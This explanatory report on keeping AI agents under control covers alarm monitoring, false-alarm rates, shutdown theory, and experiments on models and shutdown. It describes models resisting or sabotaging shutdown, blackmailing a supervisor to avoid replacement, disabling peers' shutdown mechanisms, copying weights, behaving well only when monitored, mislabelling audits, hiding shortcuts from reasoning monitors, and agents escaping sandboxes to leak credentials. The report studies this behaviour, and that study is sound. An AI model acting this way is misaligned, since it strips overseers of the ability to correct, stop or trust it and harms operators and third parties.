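Training can also make misbehavior harder to notice, because a model punished for what it writes may learn to write something else. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to someone reading only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

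Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. It discovered in spring 2026 that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, and it has since added technical protections. Fewer alarms can therefore mean that a model is behaving better or that it has stopped writing about what it does. To tell which, a company has to compare the model's reasoning with actions that the company has verified in some other way.

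### What can happen in 30 minutes

On June 27, an alarm reached the right people and they let the agents continue, so better monitoring would not have been enough. OpenAI has since changed the default from continuing to pausing when responders are unsure. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

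This is a real improvement, but an agent that acts every two seconds still takes 900 actions in 30 minutes. At that pace, 700 agents would take 630,000.

At 04:38 UTC on July 11, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data to an agent. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, working Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board. If the first alert had come at 04:38 and responders had used their full 30 minutes, hundreds of other agents could have had the credentials by the time anyone paused the test.

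The rule can therefore prevent harm only if the alert comes well before the dangerous action. That is possible when an agent spends hours or days looking for a way out of a sandbox, as these agents did. It is much harder when an agent already has the access it needs. The refund agent can send a wrongful payment in its first two seconds, so the shop needs a check before the payment goes through.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations if staff don't answer a page within a short period. It plans a graduated response to misaligned behaviour and eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that the company told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were developing such capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House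 Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that people still made the shutdown decision at that point.

After the July incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that monitors test runs for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It automatically blocks flagged actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The false-alarm problem

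Automatic shutdown avoids the delay of waiting for a person to step in, but that person might have recognised a false alarm. How much this matters depends largely on how rare dangerous actions are.

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the results look like this:

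| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The probability that any given alarm is real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

So more than 99% of alarms are false, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of harmless actions correctly. If every alarm shut the agents down, the company would have a shutdown about every 86 seconds, and nearly all of the shutdowns would be unnecessary.

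Having people review every alarm would be difficult. At 30 minutes each, 1,009.5 alarms a day would take about 505 hours of work, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would see roughly 105 false alarms for every real one, and their attention would probably fade, as it did among the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment. Anthropic has also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

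Catching every dangerous action would add only one real alarm every two days, so it would hardly change these numbers. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For about half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless actions, a hundredth of the rate in this example.

Dangerous behaviour may be even rarer in practice. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. A live monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 481 million transcripts would have raised about 481,000 false alarms.

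A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first, makes independent errors and checks only what the first has flagged, about one false alarm and nine genuine alarms would remain each day, which a small team could handle. But independence is a strong assumption, because reasoning that causes one monitor to misclassify a break-in as a simulation may well have the same effect on another.

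A company could also count flags across a whole run. Suppose the million actions come from 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, and all ten dangerous actions occur in the same run. An ordinary run would produce one false flag on average. If the company stopped a run only after six flags, and errors were again independent, it would needlessly stop a run about once every two days and would almost certainly stop the dangerous one. However, several dangerous actions would happen before the stop. That may be acceptable for an agent that probes a sandbox for hours, but even one wrongful payment or leaked customer list does harm.

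How accurate an alarm has to be also depends on what it triggers. With 105 false alarms for each real one, an automatic response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than 105 times the harm of a needless interruption. Pausing a test run wastes some computing time, while a break-in at another company does far more harm, so OpenAI could reasonably accept many false alarms in its evaluations. At a bank, stopping all payments every 86 seconds would do more damage than most misbehaving agents.

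That favours automatic responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as blocking one action or pausing one run. But these leave the agent free to try again. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with Claude Code's automated check in place, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar. Repeated blocks should therefore trigger a stronger response, up to stopping the agent altogether.

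Automatic shutdown on a single signal makes most sense when harmless activity almost never produces that signal. In a sealed test environment, such signals include a successful connection to the open internet and any use of a decoy credential that no task requires. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. The shop has fewer such signals because its agent's job is to issue refunds.

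## Why might an agent resist being switched off, and can it be designed not to?

An alarm is of little use if the agent can interfere with the shutdown that follows. An agent with enough access could disable the switch, copy its weights to another computer or persuade an employee to wait. The argument for expecting this from capable agents is older than today's language models and does not depend on their fearing death or having feelings. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses "prefer" to mean only that an agent would reliably choose one option over another.

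### The argument that most goals favour staying on

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, uses the example of a robot built only to play chess. If it is unplugged, it plays no more games. That is a very bad outcome by its own measure, so the robot will act to prevent it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer, 2026).

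The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal.
2. A shutdown would leave that goal less fully achieved.
3. The agent can foresee a shutdown and has some way to prevent or delay it.
4. By the measure of its goal, resisting gains more than it costs.

The shop's refund agent could meet all of these conditions. Suppose its goal is to clear 500 complaints, and it finds an email saying that staff will switch it off halfway through. Sending staff a misleading progress report takes seconds and might let it finish. The shop has the most control over the agent's opportunities to resist, which are few if the agent cannot read staff email or reach its own server. But more capable agents will find more ways to resist with the same access.

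A shutdown sets back some goals but not others. If the shop replaces the agent with a better one that clears the backlog, the goal of clearing complaints is still met. But Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that an agent also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a version of itself that pursues something else will do worse at achieving the current goal. It would then resist correction even when its developers had found that the goal was a mistake.

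Several mathematical results suggest that many goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a theorem by Turner and colleagues using a small maze, in which an agent can enter a room on the left or the right, or shut down for good. Each room leads to further options, so more outcomes lie beyond the two rooms than in shutdown. More of the agent's possible goals are therefore best served by entering a room than by shutting down.

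*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the idea to situations that an agent's training did not cover. The agent can shut down or move to one of n states that it can keep returning to. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its rewards for shutdown and any one of those states gives a goal that favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. Both goals fit the training equally well. The share of goals that favour staying on is then n/(n + 1), or 90% if n is nine.

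Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that counting goals predicts behaviour only if training is equally likely to produce each of them. If it were, we could not use what an agent learned in familiar situations to predict its behaviour in new ones. An agent trained to stop issuing refunds when asked would be no more likely than chance to stop sending emails when asked. Current models generalize much better than that, so the objection seems right. To predict behaviour, we need to know which goals training tends to produce, and the theorems do not establish this.

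Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the gain from staying on. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. A shop or an AI company has reason to worry about much smaller harms. Omohundro's paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) claimed only that such tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and researchers have since proposed several ways to counteract them.

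### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the agent unsure of its goal. The agent tries to produce as much value as it can for a human, without knowing exactly what the human values. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can act without asking, which is worth the average value of U, written E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either permit it or switch the agent off. A human who never errs permits only good actions, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

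Suppose the refund agent is deciding whether to pay a large batch of kettle claims. It estimates an 80% chance that the claims are genuine, in which case paying them is worth +10 to the shop, and a 20% chance that they are fraudulent, in which case paying them is worth −20.

Acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is better because the manager would block a fraudulent batch. If the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the other two options.

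Real managers do err. If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the claims are genuine or not, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

Once e exceeds one third, this is less than 4, and the agent does better by bypassing the manager. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But the agent acts on its own estimate of e, which may be wrong.

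Deferring can be worse than acting alone only if the manager sometimes blocks genuine claims. If the manager approves everything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting alone. So the inattentive approval seen in Anthropic's experiment with testers makes an off switch less useful, but in this model it gives the agent no reason to disable the switch.

Overconfidence is a bigger problem. If the agent is certain that U = +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), so it never gains by deferring and loses if the manager might err. Near-certainty is almost as bad, because an agent that puts the probability that the claims are genuine at 0.99 does better by bypassing the manager once e exceeds about 2%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, when the human is imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is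 uncertain about what the human wants.

Developers can't fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in value grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, so agents with many tools would lose more. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide.

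The game's deeper weakness is its assumption that the agent's goal really is to serve the human. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, but which is unsure what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

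### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let its overseers correct it, alter it or turn it off. Soares and colleagues also require a corrigible agent not to deceive or manipulate its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to preserve the programmers' control when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

Researchers have studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but otherwise do its job. It should not prevent anyone from pressing the button or cause them to press it, and any agents it builds should obey the button too. One obvious design rewards the agent for its work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does, but the right size for the shutdown reward is hard to choose.

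For illustration, suppose the work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that staff press the button. By giving up 1 unit of the value of its work, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected rewards are:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
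| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the shutdown reward is 0, the agent does best by keeping staff away from the button. If the reward is 20, the agent does best by getting them to press it, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to persuade them.

Utility indifference, shown in the middle row, means setting the shutdown reward equal to what the agent could expect from carrying on, so that it gains nothing by influencing the button. In this example any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 would work, but only because the agent loses 1 unit by interfering. As that loss gets smaller, the range shrinks towards exactly 10. Capable agents will probably find ways to interfere that lose them little, so the developers would have to set the reward almost exactly right and keep adjusting it as the agent's prospects change.

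Arbital's *Utility indifference* also lists the aim that the agent should want to preserve the switch. Indifference alone does not achieve this, because an indifferent agent has no reason to spend effort maintaining a switch that is useful only during a shutdown.

Soares and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler answer of penalizing an agent for tampering with the button. They argue that an agent that still gains from deceiving its programmers will search for a deception that the penalty does not cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. This is a good argument against relying on penalties, but a weaker one against using them as a backup. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

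Obeying the shutdown button may not be enough either. In Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), a system counts as shut down only when any agents it has created have also stopped. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes Carey and Everitt's stricter standard, under which shutting down must also never do harm, so an agent that stops halfway through a payment would fail it.

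### Learning from interruptions

Interruptions can also distort what an agent learns by trial and error. If staff stop a delivery robot whenever it approaches a staircase, and its learning method treats these stops as ordinary features of the world, the robot may learn to avoid the stairs or the staff. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call a learning method safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the behaviour the agent eventually learns.

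The main result, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize it, is that off-policy methods can still learn the best behaviour for their task despite interruptions, with some limits on how often these occur. Such methods can learn the best action from data gathered while the agent was doing something else. The robot learns the value of climbing the stairs as if nobody had stopped it.

This keeps interruptions during training from teaching an agent to avoid its off switch. It does not stop an agent that plans ahead from working out that a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, and a language model might work this out after processing a single email. It also does not give the agent a reason to protect the switch.

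### No preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley describes the balance that utility indifference needs as a "knife edge" and tries to avoid it by changing the structure of the agent's preferences. With ordinary preferences, if someone is torn between two options, a small improvement to one is enough to make them choose it. But a person may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference in the same way between any two trajectories, or possible "lives" of the agent, that end in shutdown at different times, so that no improvement to the longer life makes the agent prefer it.

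The agent does have preferences between trajectories of the same length, and these make it useful. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips because its training went wrong. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip, but the shutdown is more likely to come later.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shut down early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shut down late | 3 | 2 |
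| Probability of late shutdown | 10% | 90% |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips will resist, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. But for either shutdown time, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip. Resisting has the higher average only because it makes the later shutdown time more likely, and Thornley's agent will not give up paperclips for that. It allows the shutdown despite having a bad goal. The proposal's main attraction is that it could still work after attempts to give the agent good goals had failed.

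The proof applies only when resisting has some downside for the agent, no matter when it is shut down, and Thornley discusses several exceptions. For example, the agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off button because that is the most convenient place. Similarly, spare administrator accounts like those OpenAI's agents created make an agent harder to stop, whatever their purpose. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

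An agent might also treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power. If it then expects to make ten paperclips in the extra time instead of two, the proof no longer rules out resistance. Thornley expects such an agent to put so little effort into resisting that it would usually fail. The agent might also create new agents that do resist. Exact copies would share its lack of preference, but agents it trained or built in some other way might not.

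Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins on a small grid, and pressing a button extends the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins, but an agent trained on Thornley's principle presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.

Thornley argues that these agents can still invest for the future. The agent can be trained to earn the user $3 later rather than $1 now, even with a small chance of being shut down in between. But it will not sacrifice anything to stay on. The shop might sometimes want it to, for example when a fault is about to crash its server, but ordinary software can monitor for such faults. This drawback therefore seems real but manageable for an agent like this one.

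Researchers have begun to test the idea by giving agents less reward when they repeatedly choose to run for the same length of time before shutdown. In two small language models, this training reduced the average probability of accepting a lower score to delay shutdown from 62% to 30% (Qwen3-8B) and from 42% to 23% (Llama-3.1-8B). The training fell well short of eliminating this behaviour, even in multiple-choice questions about hypothetical scores.

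### Shutdown as the goal

A more radical proposal is to make shutdown the agent's goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) described agents that receive a negative reward for every moment they operate and zero reward once shut down. Such an agent would switch itself off as soon as it could, which would make it safe but not very useful.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an agent the goal of being shut down and making it earn the shutdown. Developers worried about hacking could lock the off button in a digital safe and offer access in exchange for completed work. An agent that can't hack would do the work, while one that learns to hack would open the safe and switch itself off, so the button also acts as a tripwire. For an agent that is supposed to stay offline, developers could put the shutdown procedure on a website. If OpenAI's agents had had this goal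 in May 2026, they would in principle have stopped when they first reached the internet, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

Conitzer suggests giving an agent the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal, if it can't, of being helpful. The agent would run inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any agent with worrying abilities can get out of it and reach an off button. The outer one is as strong as possible.

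An agent designed to want to be shut down could go wrong in many ways. It might learn to value pressing the off button instead of shutting down, and disable the shutdown mechanism so that it can keep pressing. It might threaten people until they switch it off, or first create other agents to make sure that it stays off. Goldstein and Robinson think the threats are manageable, partly because people who notice an agent causing trouble can let it shut down. That works less well if, for example, a hospital has come to depend on the agent.

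Conitzer lists the assumptions a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level must be enough to reach the button. Developers must test an AI at a level in between before they build a stronger one, and that AI must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger AI. The last assumption may be the least realistic, since OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations two days after discovering the break-in at its package service.

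### How far the theory applies to language models

Language model developers mostly take the more direct approach of training models to accept oversight. For example, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. It reasons, much as in the off-switch game, that training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without knowing it. But a model that follows this rule because it was trained to does not have to estimate how often its overseers err, so the one-third threshold need not apply.

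Thornley calls this kind of training a good line of defence but doubts that it will be reliable. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or the model may learn something unintended even when the rewards are correct, and developers have no dependable way to check. Resisting shutdown is also hard to define, because it is acceptable for a model to avoid shutdown by doing good work but not by flattering the manager.

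The premise that an agent pursues a goal only partly fits language models. The refund agent's instructions give it a goal, but its behaviour also depends on what it learned in training. Conitzer notes that this could also undermine the shutdown-seeking design, because a model trained to complete every task it is given might put off its "primary" goal of shutting down until it had finished the secondary one.

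The reasons models give for continuing offer some evidence about how well the theory fits. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of partly finished tasks and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent them. Most responses complied. Of those that did not, 12–26%, depending on the set of tasks, put the task ahead of the request, and others pointed out that the work was nearly done. When a message told Kimi K3 that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, the model treated this as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

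This is roughly what Omohundro's argument predicts, because these models carried on to finish something. In all three sets of tasks, they were also least likely to carry on when the message said the task had been cancelled, which left them with nothing to finish. Other responses fit the theory less well. In one set, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. That is a sensible concern when attackers can forge messages, but few of these models used the tool for checking. In another set, 52% gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not show why a model acted as it did.

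The proofs about off switches apply to agents that reliably maximize something or have preferences of a specified form, and nobody has shown that any current language model meets either condition. So a developer can't infer from any of these designs that a model will allow a shutdown. The developer has to test the model and keep the switch where the model can't reach it.

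## What do experiments show about models and shutdown?

A model shows shutdown resistance when it prevents or delays being turned off. Palisade Research tested thirteen models for this in more than 100,000 trials, described in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). Each model had to solve a list of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, and some models did so by disabling the shutdown mechanism.

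According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow shutdown even at the expense of its task, and in 2% when told to give shutdown priority over everything else.

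Thorstad does not find the first result surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Thorstad also points out that resisting did no significant harm in this task, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only when the instructions mention shutdown. Many companies probably never think to mention it, and a refund agent whose instructions leave it out would be closer to the condition in which all three models resisted.

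### Were the instructions unclear?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two Google DeepMind researchers, made the main challenge to reading these results as self-preservation. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they argued that the models had conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

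| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The third condition also changed two things at once. Gemini had sometimes done nothing because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the directions may account for part of the improvement.

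OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. Perfect scores like these don't rule out rare failures, because a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of complying 1,000 times in a row.

Palisade ran a follow-up with clearer instructions and still found some resistance to shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their test, and it worked less well than their own. They take this as further evidence that small changes in wording greatly affect the results, which makes the test a poor way to measure any underlying wish to survive.

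Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. They also think the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But they object to treating a prompt that eliminates the behaviour as a refutation, because enough searching will turn up a prompt that eliminates almost any particular behaviour. They say they found the original result on about their second attempt, which suggests that it did not depend on a long search for the right conditions.

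The two groups largely agree about the cause but disagree about how worrying it is. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one of its authors argued that a goal that comes from the instructions is much easier to control, because developers can add a rule that obeying a shutdown always comes first. A critic replied that an agent could work out anew in every session that staying on helps with its current task, and that developers cannot write a rule for every harmful shortcut like this.

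The rule takes little effort to add and clearly worked on these models, so the shop should include it. But the critic is right that it covers only the conflicts that someone has foreseen. Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a similar point when they describe the result as evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

### Models facing replacement

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model working for a fictional company could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to a summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider in the study showed at least some willingness to do things like blackmail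 or corporate espionage. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

The obvious explanation is again a conflict of goals, and the LessWrong post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* extends the argument about unclear instructions to this study. But in one variation, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had exactly the same priorities as they did, and most of them still resorted to blackmail, which makes that explanation harder to accept. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes treated self-preservation as important in itself and sometimes doubted that the replacement really shared their priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives, including distrust of the set-up.

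A reader could reasonably suspect that the scenario steered the models toward blackmail, because the emails gave them both a reason for it and the means. The scenario shows that these models could choose blackmail, but an ordinary inbox would rarely contain both.

Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier results of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. DeepMind also found that businesses almost never write such prompts. These findings are good evidence about ordinary use, but they do not explain why models without an explicit goal resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's variation.

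Newer models do much better on the original test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes some of the methods. It found that training on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and cut misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

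A model can therefore score well on a well-known test and still have problems elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures and found a scenario in which agents objected to a training experiment on another model's behalf and then had to run it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. Lynch and colleagues caution that they used only some of these models when searching for failures, so a low failure rate may just mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make that model fail.

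### Models protecting other models

If a model resists shutdown in a way that spoils its own task, the goal of finishing that task cannot explain the resistance. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of resistance in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led from the University of California, Berkeley. In a fictional company, one AI agent had to grade a second agent's work or manage the server that held the second agent's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the second agent's shutdown. The instructions never asked the first agent to prevent this, but it could learn from company records how well the two had worked together.

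All eight models protected the other agent in some trials. They inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they expected monitoring. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of an agent with a good record of cooperation in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it knew of another agent, compared with 1% when it did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would shut the other agent down, which lets the operator know they were not done.

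The most striking figure, 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, is also among the least reliable. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, found the same general pattern but could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, so the 99.7% should count as a measurement from early 2026, not a lasting property of the model.

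The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this test protected the employee about as much as the agent, which makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation. It seems more plausible to me that models apply their safety training about not harming others too broadly than that they share a wish to survive, but neither study identified the cause.

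 Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) says that the term "peer-preservation" only describes the behaviour and does not imply genuine intent.

Reducing one form of the behaviour may not reduce the rest. The replication followed an open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The rate at which it copied weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate at which it behaved properly only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, and the total hardly changed. This is a single small model, but a developer that tracked only copied weights would have reported a large improvement.

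Models may also protect each other from retraining, which matters because companies use models to monitor and grade other models. Lynch and colleagues had models audit an agent that had refused an operator's instruction and label the agent compliant or non-compliant. When told that a "non-compliant" label would lead to training that removed the refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten. GPT-5.4 made no such errors. When the consequence was reversed, none of the three models mislabelled anything in 30 runs, so the stated consequence caused the errors, not difficulty in judging the transcript.

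### Have rates fallen?

In a more recent study, from October 2026, Biyani and colleagues tested models with 63,000 requests to stop partway through software work. Each request carried an operator's signature that the models could check with a tool. Models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had failure rates of 0.3% or lower in all three settings.

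These rates are far below Palisade's 88% to 95%, but Palisade gave models a chance to tamper with a shutdown mechanism, while Biyani and colleagues recorded only how models responded to a request. Grok 4.6 ignored at most 0.4% of signed requests, whereas Grok 4 resisted in 72% of Palisade's trials even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Better training probably explains some of that difference, but measuring how much would require running both models on the same test. Biyani and colleagues did not test OpenAI's newer Astra models.

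The low rates depend heavily on the signature check. The table shows results on the second set of benchmark tasks, Terminal-Bench 2. In the last column, the stop request was a fake hidden in a file or query result, so the right response was to keep working.

| Model | Ignored request, with signature check | Ignored request, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
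| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't verify who sent a message can't reliably tell its operator from an attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both, so anyone who could add text to its input could probably stop it. Fable 5 was wary of both. A shop would want some of that wariness when a customer's message tells its refund agent to stop work, even though Fable 5's 23% result looks bad as a measure of shutdown resistance.

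Models sometimes failed to comply even after the tool had confirmed the request's signature. In the developer conversations, these cases made up 60.8% of non-compliant responses and a little under 1% of all responses. On the benchmark tasks, most non-compliant models issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so monitoring only for refusals would miss them.

### Test results and ordinary use

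A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. It might comply to get a good score, which would hide resistance that could appear outside the test, or it might treat the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle and resist when it otherwise would not.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning contains signs of the second possibility. In 33% of the runs in which it did not comply, it raised the idea that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. When it was instructed in advance to comply, it failed to do so less often, but it raised this idea in 89% of the remaining failures. Rajamanoharan and Nanda give these figures only for non-compliant runs, so the figures do not show whether the suspicion caused the resistance. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible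 test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These are too few runs to show whether suspicion affects behavior, and a model can suspect a test without writing so.

More realistic material makes tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. After the shutdown exchange, the estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark transcripts and 0.79 for the developer conversations. Transcripts from real use scored 0.81, so the two models rated the developer conversations about as realistic as real use. The models being tested may still detect clues that these two missed.

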